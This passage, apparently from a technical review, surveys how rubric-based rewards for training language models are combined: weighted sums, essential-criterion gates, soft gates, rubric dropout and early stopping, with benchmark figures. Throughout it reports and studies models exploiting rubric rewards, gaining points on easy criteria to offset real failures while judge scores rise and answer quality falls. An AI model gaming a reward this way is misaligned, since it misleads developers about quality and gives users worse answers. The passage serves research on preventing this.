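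*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to summing the criteria. Its best evidence is that the grouped reward recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness without changing the wording of any criterion. In science, however, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there.

The study also contains evidence for the other explanation. The researchers added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The added criterion had the average weight of a ProRubric group, so in a rubric with four groups it controlled a fifth of the reward. It also covered nearly the same things as the physician criteria,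 so the researchers don't count it as part of their method.

The two explanations are compatible. A rule for combining criteria can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, and when scores are summed, a model can offset a new penalty by gaining points on other criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies on criteria that depend on each other. For example, credit for using evidence should count only if the facts are right. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, the plain sum scored 66.5. Writing the condition into the dependent criterion raised the score to 70.2, and applying the condition when combining the scores raised it to 73.3. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses missing and defective criteria by repairing the rubric before training starts.

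### Gates for essential criteria

Another way to limit compensation is to decide which criteria an answer must meet. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional and score it between 0 and 1. They multiply the weighted sum by a gate:

$$m=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria score from } 0.5 \text{ to below } 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

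An answer can thus be imperfect on one essential criterion, but no number of additional points can make up for failing one.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and compared their method with a reward for the final answer alone. On three training sets, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Besides the gate, the method added rubrics, used exact checks for some criteria and rescaled scores within each group, so we can't tell from these gains how much the gate contributed.

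Lv and colleagues tested a gate on its own, setting a dependent criterion's credit to zero whenever its prerequisite failed, and it made results worse. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate gave an average of 64.0, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 64.1 and 66.6. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid credit when the judge is unsure or wrong about the prerequisite.

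Their alternative is a soft gate. If the judge gives a criterion probability $p$ and its prerequisite probability $q$, the adjusted probability is

$$p\,\big[q+(1-q)\lambda\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of credit that survives a failed prerequisite. With $p=0.9$, $q=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the criterion keeps a probability of 0.47. A hard gate that counts 0.4 as a failure would leave nothing. The soft gate averaged 72.6 with Qwen and 73.9 with Llama. People who compared 250 pairs of answers also preferred its results to the plain sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. The method needs a map of which criteria depend on which, and a missing link leaves the false credit in place.

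Strict gates are easier to justify in a benchmark, where no model has to learn from the score. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, gives zero to answers that fail certain preconditions, such as leaving the existing tests untouched. If an answer fails other essential criteria, the benchmark only caps its score, for example at 0.60.

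If every response in a GRPO group scores zero, the group provides no training signal. When the clinical researchers combined all their criteria into one set, the responses received identical rewards in about two thirds of GRPO groups, roughly what one would expect if each of eight responses had a 5% chance of passing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that a graded reward for search results gave 41.4% of prompts a usable update, 6.4 times as many as a pass-or-fail reward. But the graded reward did no better than leaving the search queries unchanged until the researchers added expert criteria.

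### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes which criteria count rather than how they combine. At each training step, it removes a random fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted score on the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

Before GRPO standardizes the rewards, this multiplies a response's expected lead over its group by $1-f$ and adds noise with variance

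$$f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\,\delta_i^2$$

where $\delta_i$ is the response's verdict on criterion $i$ minus the group average. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. With $f=0.5$, both leads average 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow advantage less reliable, though on average an easy criterion still pays as much relative to a hard one as before. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work and not as an established mechanism.

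They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers on benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
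| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. At 60% dropout, the late medical score was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ, and its late medical score was only 27.0. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

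Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each criterion independently with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time. This change improved Claude's scores in both domains at every model size.

Stopping early would have worked better than continuing with dropout. Without dropout, the 8B model peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, above the late scores of every dropout run. The peak is hard to find because the training judge's score keeps rising after it and Claude costs 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap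 between the two probabilities was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.
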